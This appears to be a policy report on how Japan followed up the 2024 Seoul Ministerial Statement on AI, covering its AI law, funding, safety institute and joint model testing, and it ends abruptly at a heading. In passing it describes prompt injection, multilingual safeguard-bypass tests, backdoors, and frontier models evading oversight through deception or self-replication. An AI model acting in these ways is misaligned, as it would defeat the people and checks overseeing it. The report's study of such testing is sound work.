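# Japan and the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI: what it agreed to in May 2024 and what it did next

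## What did Japan agree to in Seoul?

The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is a short, non-binding text. Ministers from Japan and 26 other countries, along with a representative of the European Union, adopted it on 22 May 2024, the second day of a summit in South Korea. It has a preamble, a chapter on each of the three aims in its title, and a closing part on next steps. The safety chapter deals mostly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time.

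### The summits and the Hiroshima AI Process

The United Kingdom opened the summit series at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts that 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration there calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Korea and Britain co-hosted the follow-up in Seoul, a smaller event, and added innovation and inclusivity to an agenda that had been about safety. Some critics thought the broader agenda diluted the series, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint. France was to hold the next summit in Paris in February 2025.

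Governments issued two main texts in Seoul. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). In an annex, they set out a shared ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. The larger group of ministers adopted the Ministerial Statement the next day. Only the ministers' text includes the plan to identify risk thresholds. Sixteen companies separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

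Japan's own diplomacy is most visible in the leaders' Declaration, which backs the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 launched that process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to agree on international rules for generative AI and other advanced systems. According to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), the members agreed on a full framework seven months later. The framework includes guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The drafters kept some wording abstract so that parties with different views could accept it. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission noted in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023).

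All this predates Seoul, so Japan's work under the Hiroshima name is weak evidence that the Ministerial Statement changed anything. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio could not join the leaders' session live and sent a video message, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio* (2024), in which he called the Seoul and Hiroshima initiatives "complementary to one another". He argued that deeper international discussion of AI safety would help get developers to carry out the Hiroshima code. He also mentioned the Friends Group, a voluntary group of 49 countries and regions that he had launched earlier that month to support the Hiroshima process. The only AI risk he named was disinformation, a word that does not occur in the Ministerial Statement.

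### Who spoke for Japan, and who adopted the text

Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the ministers' sessions rather than a cabinet minister. He was Nishida Shoji of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), and his post is the third political rank in a Japanese ministry. Japan had done much the same at Bletchley Park. MIC's report of that meeting, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), records that Nishida's predecessor told the ministerial session about a Japanese voice-translation app.

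Nishida attended two sessions in Seoul. In the session on safety, according to MIC's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), he introduced the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government had set up that February to work on evaluation methods. He said that it would work with foreign partners on an interoperable standard for assessing AI risk. He also reported on the Friends Group. In the other session, on sustainability and resilience, participants discussed energy and environmental threats, effects on the labour market, and false information. MIC records no remark by Nishida there. Its summary of the day also doesn't mention thresholds, although they became the most concrete item in the text that Japan adopted.

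China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not adopt the statement. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* notes that China "engaged in today's discussions" and that Britain looked forward to further engagement. Brazil and Ireland, which had both taken part at Bletchley Park, are not listed as adopters either.

### What the ministers undertook

The Ministerial Statement does not legally bind Japan. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Seoul agreements were not binding, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the text among the summits' "voluntary outcomes". The statement has no ratification clause, no reporting duty and no body to monitor compliance. In the preamble (P2), the ministers also acknowledge their "different domestic capacities", which leaves each government room to decide how much it can do. Readers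 therefore have to judge the strength of each undertaking mainly by its verb.

Most of the verbs in the safety chapter (1.1–1.6) are mild. The ministers call it imperative to guard against the full range of AI risks, and they "encourage" developers and others to assess and reduce harm (1.1). In 1.2, they "recognize" their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. They also recognize an "increasing role" in promoting credible external evaluations, meaning tests by someone other than the developer, but only for frontier models that developers build in their own countries and that could pose severe risks. Japan may have few such models, since the companies whose thresholds researchers usually compare (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) are all foreign.

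Two paragraphs describe kinds of severe risk (1.3 and 1.4), and another reaffirms that developers bear a particular responsibility for the safety of their systems (1.5). Only paragraph 1.6 sets out something the governments "plan" to do. Through their safety institutes or similar bodies, they plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The paragraph adds that testing methods need to account for different cultures and languages. Nishida's remark about an interoperable standard relates to this paragraph.

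The ministers commit to more in the innovation chapter (2.1–2.4). They first recognize, in general terms, that governments should fund research, train workers and consider legal frameworks for personal data and copyright (2.1). They then "intend" to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance (2.2). In 2.3 they write for the first time that they "are committed", here to making AI-related resources easier to get for small firms, startups, universities and individuals, and to improving what is available to researchers. The text does not define these resources, but they would seem to include computing power, data and trained models.

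The statement has no chapter on resilience, although there was a session on it. In 2.4, the ministers "recognize" the importance of resilience and sustainability, encourage companies to consider their energy use and adopt low-power chips, and welcome joint work on retraining employees. Resilience appears once more in W1, in a line thanking the Korean and British hosts.

On inclusivity (3.1–3.3), the ministers "are committed" to promoting AI education, including through training and digital literacy (3.2), and to supporting advances in AI that could help with problems such as climate change and global health (3.3). They use weaker language about developing countries, saying that they "recognize the need" to strengthen cooperation in joint research and talent development, and "seek to" foster governance that includes those countries.

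The firmest verb in the document appears in the commitments on access, education and the promotion of AI technology, but in none of the safety paragraphs. This is probably because 28 parties can easily agree to support education, so it doesn't show which issues mattered most to them.

In the closing part (W1–W4), the ministers thank the hosts, resolve to work together on future evidence-based reports about AI risk (W2), set out the threshold plan (W3), and reaffirm their shared intent in general terms (W4). The report series that W2 refers to has continued, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical risks and on loss of control, which are close to the two severe risks that the ministers singled out.

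The Japanese translation that MIC published, *安全、革新的で包摂的なAIの発展のためのソウル閣僚声明* (2024), differs slightly from the English in how firmly it words some statements. It uses "commit" in the same three paragraphs and keeps "plan" in 1.6. In W3, however, "we plan to collaborate" becomes "we cooperate", and the "ambition" of having proposals before Paris softens into a "wish" (願い). The translation also drops "intend" from 2.2, so these changes look more like the translator's habit than policy.

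### The threshold plan

In W3, the governments plan to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They state "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The text sets no threshold and doesn't commit any government to adopting any resulting proposals.

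Descriptions of W3 have often overstated it. The UK Government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but W3 does not contain the word "shared". The law firm Freshfields was closer to the wording when it told clients that the signatories had "set the ambition" to develop the thresholds.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold instead specifies an ability that calls for extra safety measures once a model has it. Capabilities are easier to test than risks,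 but they are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

For example, paragraph 1.3 describes a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as a terrorist group, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Researchers can test for at least part of this capability, for instance by comparing how people with little training perform on relevant tasks with and without a model.

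The test result alone does not tell a government whether the risk is severe. For that it needs a level. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the risk as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll without AI is 10 deaths a year. A new model, released with no safeguards, raises the chance of success to 5 in 10,000 and the expected toll to 50, adding 40 deaths a year. If governments had agreed that 20 added deaths a year counts as severe, this model would be over the threshold.

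Suppose the developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, monitors its use and vets customers for sensitive work, and these safeguards lower the chance of success to 1.2 in 10,000. The expected toll falls to 12, of which the model adds 2. Under the wording of W3, the model is still above the threshold, because the ministers chose to measure risk before mitigation. Crossing the threshold shows that the model needs safeguards, but does not by itself settle whether anyone may release it. W3 does not specify who would judge whether the safeguards are adequate or how much remaining risk is tolerable.

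Nobody can yet set the real numbers with much confidence. Anterola and colleagues decline to set a quantitative limit for biological weapons because they find the evidence too thin. The companies describe their thresholds in words instead. OpenAI's "High" level refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale". These definitions resemble one another and paragraph 1.3, but two evaluators could apply any one of them to the same model and disagree.

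Better measurement would not remove the need for a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a session on thresholds during the Paris summit, where experts from the nuclear and aviation industries and from AI companies discussed how safe is safe enough. They acknowledged that any threshold involves such a judgement. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to make it. Companies can set limits for themselves, but deciding how much risk the public should have to bear is more properly a government's role, which is a reason to take W3 seriously despite its weak verb.

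The other severe risk in the text is that a model might evade human oversight (1.4), for example by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting autonomously without human approval. The ministers refer here to a model's "capability or propensity", but only to capability in 1.3. An evaluator would therefore need to know what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The product above is also hard to apply, since there is no human attacker whose attempts could be counted. The ministers say it is important to gather more empirical data on highly agentic systems, which act with considerable independence.

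### What one could check later

Six of the undertakings are specific enough to compare with what Japan did afterwards. Only the first has a date.

| Undertaking | Paragraph and verb | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | W3, "plan" | Proposals that Japan made or helped to make before the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 |
| External evaluation | 1.2, "recognize" | Steps to promote outside testing of frontier models developed in Japan that could pose severe risks |
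| Shared testing guidelines | 1.6, "plan" | Guidelines written with other countries' institutes; exchange of evaluation datasets |
| Access to AI resources | 2.3, "are committed" | Computing power, data or models made easier to get for small firms, startups, universities and individuals |
| AI education | 3.2, "are committed" | Programmes for AI skills and digital literacy |
| Work with developing countries | 3.2, "recognize the need"; 3.3, "seek to" | Joint research and training; a part for these countries in discussions on governance |

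## Which ministries took the commitments forward, and what did they do on innovation, inclusivity and resilience?

There seems to be no published record that the Japanese government put any ministry or office in charge of the Seoul Ministerial Statement. MIC, whose vice-minister attended the sessions, named no follow-up body in its report of the meeting. Neither the AI Promotion Act of 2025 nor the national AI plan of July 2026 mentions the statement. Officials may have divided up the work internally, but outsiders can only compare what each ministry did with the statement's text.

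The statement has one line in the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on the state of AI policy. The line is part of a list of past summits and the number of countries that backed each outcome, on a slide about bringing a future summit to Japan. MOFA's *AI Diplomacy*, an overview of the foreign ministry's work, likewise mentions Seoul as one of four summits Japan took part in.

### Who does what

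In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office names a lead ministry for many of the measures. MIC leads on the Friends Group, data centres and the networks that connect them. METI, the industry ministry, leads on chips, robots and help for small firms. MOFA leads on building AI partnerships with developing countries, and the Digital Agency on AI in government offices. The Cabinet Office handles most of the rest, including the AI law and the plan itself. The Cabinet Secretariat, a separate office that works directly for the prime minister and cabinet, is mainly responsible for cybersecurity.

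| Measure | Lead | Start | Closest part of the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIAC, computing for model developers | METI | February 2024 | 2.3 |
| Friends Group | MIC | 2 May 2024 | 3.3 |
| AI Promotion Act | Cabinet Office | May 2025 | 2.1 |
| Data-centre siting | MIC, with METI | By July 2025 | 2.4 |
| Support for AI skills at work | Cabinet Office | By July 2025 | 2.4 |
| Programmes for developing countries | MOFA, with MIC | 2025 | 3.2 |
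| National AI plans | Cabinet Office | December 2025 | 2.1, 2.2 |
| AI tool for officials, wide release | Digital Agency | 2026 | 2.2 |
| Stricter data-centre efficiency rules | METI | April 2026 | 2.4 |
| Project YATA-Shield | Cabinet Secretariat | By July 2026 | None |

GENIAC and the Friends Group match particular Seoul undertakings most closely, but both predate the statement. The other measures came later or have no clear starting date. No ministry presents any of these measures as a response to Seoul in the official documents that describe them.

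### The AI Promotion Act

A government study group prepared for the law with an interim report in February 2025. Kiuchi Minoru, then minister of state for science and technology policy, summarised the report for foreign journalists in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi, 2025). He said that the public had many concerns about AI and that Japan was developing and using it more slowly than other countries. The group proposed stronger central leadership, a national plan, government guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, and a role for the state in gathering information and advising companies. It proposed leaving specific harms largely to existing laws in each field.

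This was a lighter approach than the government had signalled in early 2024, when it seemed to favour strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*.

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took effect partly on 4 June and fully on 1 September. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, most of them about what the state should do. Under the basic principles in Article 3, Japan is to keep the ability to develop AI at home, make its AI industry more competitive and try to lead international cooperation. One principle covers harm, listing crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI. The Act does not mention the severe risks in the Seoul text, which are chemical or biological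 weapons and the loss of human control.

The Act's duties differ in strength. Universities and research institutes "are to endeavor" to develop AI and train specialists, and citizens are to endeavor to learn about it. Businesses that supply or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures (Article 7). Foreign companies doing AI business in Japan should expect the Act to cover them too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

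Article 16 gives the government most of its means of dealing with harm. Suppose a company sells a tool that clones actors' voices without their permission. The government can study the case, work out countermeasures, and give the company advice or guidance. The company has a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no fine or other penalty if it refuses. The actors would have to rely on other law, for example by claiming damages. Under the July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office is to lead work on guidance about how tort law applies to the unauthorised use of voices.

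The Act also creates an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. It can ask ministries, local governments and public bodies for documents and explanations. According to the Cabinet Office, it is supported by a group of bureau chiefs and a group of section chiefs, both drawn from every ministry, and a panel of 16 experts from business, universities and elsewhere. Its legal tasks are to draft the national plan, promote its implementation and coordinate measures to promote AI. They do not specifically include following up the Seoul undertakings, although such a body could easily have done so.

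It is unclear how much of this follows from Seoul. The line about legal frameworks in 2.1 is too general to explain a particular law. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in keeping with "international norms", and the Headquarters adopted a set on 19 December 2025. When Kiuchi summarised the study group's report, the norms he named were the OECD's AI principles and those of the Hiroshima process. His slides mention the 2023 summit in Britain but not the one in Seoul.

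### The national plan and the money behind it

The cabinet adopted the first plan under the Act on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026, and it intends to revise the plan every year. The second plan focuses mostly on "vertical AI", meaning systems built for one field of work, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. In one example of vertical AI, MUFG Bank and the Tokyo company Sakana AI have been testing a system that drafts loan-approval papers and runs financial simulations for corporate lending.

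This fits 2.2, which names manufacturing, logistics and finance. The plan lists all three, but it also lists agriculture, policing, shipbuilding and many other fields. Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) that a draft strategy designated 19 fields for intensive support and gave labour shortages and national strength as the reasons.

Japan's low use of AI is another likely cause, since it would have given the government reason to promote AI even without a summit. In a government survey for 2024, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Microsoft ranked Japan 48th in the world for everyday use in early 2026, though with the third-fastest growth.

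Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae said in December 2025 that the government would invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI-related measures, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. That figure covers all AI policy, and no breakdown shows how much serves the aims of the Seoul text. In a footnote to the July plan, the Cabinet Office also cites projections of combined public and private investment by fiscal 2040, which add up to 101.6 trillion yen but are not budgeted spending. The provisional English translation garbles the categories, but the largest item, 68 trillion yen, seems to be for semiconductors.

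The Digital Agency has built a generative AI tool for government staff called Gennai (the plan spells it "GENAI"). Takaichi had promised it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026, and the July plan puts the number of government employees at 180,000. The agency also intends to make the software open-source so that local governments can adopt it. The ministers in Seoul had only recognised that AI could benefit public administration, so Japan did more here than it had agreed to.

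### Access to computing and data

GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) is the Japanese program closest to the firmer commitment in 2.3, on access to AI resources for small firms, universities and individuals. METI and NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial technology, have run it since February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit.

Developers compete for places in each round. METI helps the winners secure computing power and subsidises the cost. According to *GENIAC* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, the processors are in Japan, and the support also covers part of the cost of preparing data and developing models. The first three rounds ran from February to August 2024, October 2024 to April 2025, and August 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026, METI chose 16 projects for the fourth round, as it announced in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the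 development of AI Models* (2026). The announcement has no budget figure.

GENIAC meets part of 2.3. Startups and academic groups have received support, but so has SoftBank, a large company, and the programme is of no direct use to individuals. METI aims to build up Japan's own capacity to develop generative AI, and the OECD entry also lists reducing dependence on foreign infrastructure as an aim. Those aims were in place before May 2024, so the programme would probably have continued without the Seoul statement.

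Article 12 of the Act requires the government to expand large computing facilities and datasets and make them widely available to research institutions and businesses. Under the July plan, the education ministry is to develop a successor to the supercomputer Fugaku and expand shared computing for researchers. METI subsidises the adoption of AI by smaller companies.

Parliament has also amended the law on personal information. Organisations will be able to pass personal data to third parties without the person's consent if the data are used solely for AI development or similar statistical work. Unlike the AI Promotion Act, this amendment includes penalties for breaking its conditions. The regulator was still preparing the detailed rules in July 2026.

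### The Friends Group

Kishida launched the Friends Group at an OECD meeting on 2 May 2024. Most of the 49 original members belonged to the OECD, as CFISS notes in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, so at first the group did little towards the ministers' aim in 3.3 of bringing in developing countries. Its membership has since become more mixed, with Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joining by October 2025. MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) counted 57 countries and one region that month, and the total had reached 66 by March 2026.

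The group's members, as listed in MIC's slides from December 2025, include the EU and 23 of the 27 countries that adopted the Ministerial Statement. The other four, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, are not on the list. Japan could have used the group to follow up the statement with most of the other signatories, but it kept to the Hiroshima agenda.

The members first met in person in Tokyo on 27–28 February 2025. About 40 countries and regions took part, according to MIC's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), which describes the meeting as a chance for developing countries to learn about AI policy. Participants presented their policies and visited NEC and a national research institute. Japan also announced a "Partners' Community" of 16 companies and international organisations, including Google, OpenAI and the World Bank.

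The second meeting, on 15–16 March 2026, had 190 participants. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) lists 34 of the 66 members as attending, nine of them at ministerial level. Attendance fell slightly while membership grew by about a third from its original level. Joining requires little of a government, so the number of members is a poor measure of what the group does.

The action plan from that meeting, Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), is voluntary and covers about a year. Members and partners offer training, workshops on the OECD principles, seminars on governance, and a joint study of how different governance frameworks fit together, which MIC leads with Singapore's media regulator and a South Korean preparatory school. Several of the companies' entries mainly describe things they already do, such as publishing documentation on their models. One item, a workshop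 by the European non-profit SaferAI on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, comes close to the severe risks discussed in Seoul. The members cite a G7 ministers' meeting and the 2026 summit in India as background, but not Seoul.

### Training for developing countries and at home

Since Seoul, Japan has announced AI partnerships with India and African countries in August 2025, ASEAN in October and Central Asia in December. The partnership with India has at least led to regular talks, including a first "strategic dialogue" in Mumbai and Bengaluru in April 2026. Such announcements give little indication of how many people learn anything, so the results of particular programmes are more useful.

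JICA, Japan's aid agency, ran an online course on AI for people in developing countries in 2025 and planned a larger one for 2026. It also wants to connect AI specialists with local industries through universities and research institutes that Japanese aid has supported. MIC and the World Bank are setting up an AI Academy with courses in Japan for Friends Group members. The subjects include infrastructure, training specialists, small AI models, and applications in local languages. Teaching about applications in local languages fits the ministers' wish in 3.2 for AI to reflect linguistic diversity.

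MOFA's smaller programme brought AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam to Japan for a week in March 2026. They visited Japanese AI companies and met policymakers, according to MOFA's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). A week of visits can build contacts but won't give a country the ability to design AI systems.

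These programmes all began after the statement, so it could have influenced them. But MOFA says their purpose is to spread "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and to help Japanese AI companies expand abroad.

The commitment on education in 3.2 also applies at home. Article 15 of the Act requires the government to promote AI education, and the July plan includes trials in schools and more training for teachers. The goal is for every citizen to be able to use AI appropriately. Among people in Japan who didn't use generative AI in 2024, 38.6% said they did not know how, almost as many as the 40.4% who saw no need for it.

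### Energy, jobs and infrastructure

Japan has done more about the energy use of data centres than the ministers asked of governments in 2.4. In May 2026 Komori Takuo, who had represented MIC at Bletchley Park and was by then a vice-minister at METI, described two measures to his G7 counterparts (METI, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister Komori Visits the French Republic*, 2026).

One measure is "Watt-Bit Collaboration". Under it, the government encourages companies to build data centres where low-carbon power and grid connections are available, and telecommunications networks expand to match. Kiuchi's July 2025 slides already include the idea of planning power and communications together. The other measure is a set of energy-efficiency rules for data centres, which the government tightened in April 2026. Komori presented both as a response to the rapid growth in electricity demand Japan expects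 from AI. The measures' effect on consumption is still unclear, and total demand could rise even if each data centre becomes more efficient.

The evidence on low-power chips is weaker. METI leads research on advanced AI semiconductors, and the July plan supports technology that combines optical and electronic components, which could reduce the power needed to move data. But the plan emphasizes performance and secure supply more than energy use, and sets no target for chips' power consumption.

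The Cabinet Office works with the education, labour and industry ministries to coordinate support for workers who want to learn AI skills. The July plan adds courses for particular occupations, including courses for "Advanced Essential Workers", its term for people in essential jobs who could earn more by using digital technology. The government also intends to study which jobs AI replaces and which it complements. The plan doesn't say how many people will be trained or how much money will be spent, so it is hard to tell how large the effort is.

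The government's main measure to protect critical infrastructure is Project YATA-Shield, a cybersecurity package that responds to the risk of AI systems finding software flaws and carrying out attacks on their own. Protecting such infrastructure was not among the Seoul undertakings, although it fits "resilience" in a broad sense. The government warns infrastructure operators to strengthen their defences, tests measures in finance and a few other sectors before extending them, and helps train specialists. It is also using frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own most important systems.

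## What has Japan done about safety testing and risk thresholds?

Japan has published guides to safety testing and joined other countries in testing models. It does not seem to have proposed a risk threshold before the Paris summit or since. Japan AISI does most of the testing work, but in its first two years it was too small to test frontier models on its own.

### Japan AISI

Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, and it opened on 14 February 2024. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists the institute's provisional duties as studying standards for safety evaluation, studying evaluation methods, and working with similar institutes abroad, but does not include testing models.

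The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that METI and the Digital Agency oversee. According to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), twelve ministries and agencies, including the police and the defence ministry, take part in its work, along with five technical bodies. The Cabinet Office runs the council where they discuss policy. The institute's director, Murakami Akiko, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

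Japan AISI appears to have no legal power to demand access to a model. The Cabinet Office wants it to give technical support to government inquiries under the AI Promotion Act, but companies face no penalty for refusing to cooperate with those inquiries. The institute therefore depends on agreements with developers. It signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 to share information on evaluation, work together on testing tools, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The government's summary does not mention access to unreleased models.

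The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a paper on strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs at other public bodies, and a budget of 380 million yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. Britain's institute had more than 200 people and had started with £100 million, or about 20 billion yen.

Takaichi told her ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff at the institute, as in Britain, and the government set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen it. That is about 23 times the earlier figure, but it again came from a supplementary budget, and officials were still looking for a stable source of funds. Their roadmap sets lower targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

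The same paper reports that the institute lacked the staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and that it did not check models for backdoors, hidden ways of making a system misbehave. It relied on national research institutes and outside contractors, and as a result had produced only guides for companies. In January, METI had similarly blamed weak staffing and funding for the institute's limits in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

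### What the guides tell developers to check

Japan AISI published two guides in September 2024, four months after the Seoul statement. The first, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), is for companies that develop or provide systems built on large language models. It covers ten areas: harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality, and whether anyone can later verify how the system worked.

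For each area, the institute describes the state a developer should aim for and what could go wrong, and gives example checks. To test robustness, an evaluator enters the same question several times, or with typing errors, and sees whether the answers stay consistent. To test privacy, the evaluator tries to recover personal information from the training data.

The guide sets no pass mark. For harmful output, for example, developers measure how offensive the system's answers are and check for any "problems with the score", but they decide what score would be a problem.

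They also do most of the testing themselves. The institute says outside evaluation can play a "complementary role", and expects it to develop in AI as auditing did in accounting. The institute is mildly encouraging the external testing that the ministers discussed in 1.2, though not specifically for frontier models.

The second guide, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out whether its defences work. It divides the work into three stages: planning and preparation, planning and carrying out attacks, and reporting the results with a plan for improvement. One common attack is prompt injection, where the tester tries to make a system ignore its rules by hiding instructions in the material it reads.

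For a revised edition in March 2025, the institute red-teamed a trial system that looks up documents before it answers. It published the steps and sample reports so that companies could copy the procedure.

Both guides are useful for ordinary products, but they only partly cover the severe risks in the Seoul statement. Under the evaluation guide, an evaluator requests chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information and checks that the system refuses or leaves out the dangerous material.

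Two models could both pass the check by refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. One might know too little chemistry to help, while the other could guide a novice through the whole process if someone got past its safeguards. The ministers were concerned with the second model, because paragraph 1.3 is about what a model can do and W3 measures risk before mitigation. An evaluator would need to test the models without their safeguards to tell them apart.

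The institute has since expanded the evaluation guide. In March 2025 it added checks for systems that handle images, such as whether a harmless picture and a harmless sentence become harmful when combined. In July 2026 it revised the guide to cover AI agents, after collecting more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 documents. The revision added two areas, on how agents behave autonomously and how they interact with outside systems. These come closest to the ministers' concern about human oversight in 1.4.

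| Severe risk in the Seoul text | Closest check in the evaluation guide | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons (1.3) | Does the system refuse requests for such information? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Getting round safeguards (1.4) | Can the developer observe and control risky actions, such as an agent gaining extra permissions? | Actions that the developer did not define as risky in advance |
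| Manipulation and deception (1.4) | Does the system steer users into choices that harm them? | Deception of the people who oversee the model |
| Replicating and adapting without approval (1.4) | None among the examples in the 2026 summary | The whole risk |

The evaluation guide's foreign sources include the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which experts had prepared for discussion at the Seoul summit. But the guide is based mainly on Japanese guidelines for businesses from April 2024, and it takes its six core principles from them.

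In September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source tool with test data so that companies could run checks based on the guides. NEC and other contractors developed the tool. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements, according to Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026).

### Joint tests with other countries

Japan has done more on the plan in 1.6 to share datasets, work together on testing guidelines and allow for different languages. Most of this work has gone through the international network of safety institutes, an idea that the leaders, rather than the ministers, had endorsed in Seoul. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for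 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network has published results from three joint exercises. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text.

The second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025, is the most relevant to Japan. Developers may tune a model's safeguards mainly on English, so the model may answer a request in another language that it would refuse in English. To look for such gaps, the teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The tests covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts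 dealt with privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the gap varied with the type of harm. The automated grader was also uneven, so the teams concluded that human checks were still necessary. They also found that translators needed to adapt prompts to local culture, because a literal translation may no longer test the same thing. These findings are directly relevant to the ministers' point about cultural and linguistic diversity. The harm categories tested did not include chemical or biological weapons.

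The network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The teams mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, so the results are weak evidence of how safe any particular model is.

The Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the network's work on joint testing, but Japan's share is hard to judge because Singapore's institute led the multilingual exercise and published the detailed report. The evidence of Japan's contribution on datasets is clearer. The National Institute of Informatics, one of Japan AISI's five partner bodies, built a dataset for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, and Japan AISI supplied it to other countries.

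The results on guidelines are more scattered. The interoperable standard that Nishida mentioned in Seoul has not appeared. The institute has compared Japan's business guidelines with their American counterpart, and its staff help write international standards through ISO, the global standards body. In February 2026, the network published a paper on where its members agree about AI evaluation and which questions are still open.

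Japan AISI also works with individual partners. It held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8–9 October 2026, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The Korean side presented its red teaming of AI systems that handle more than text.

### What became of the threshold plan

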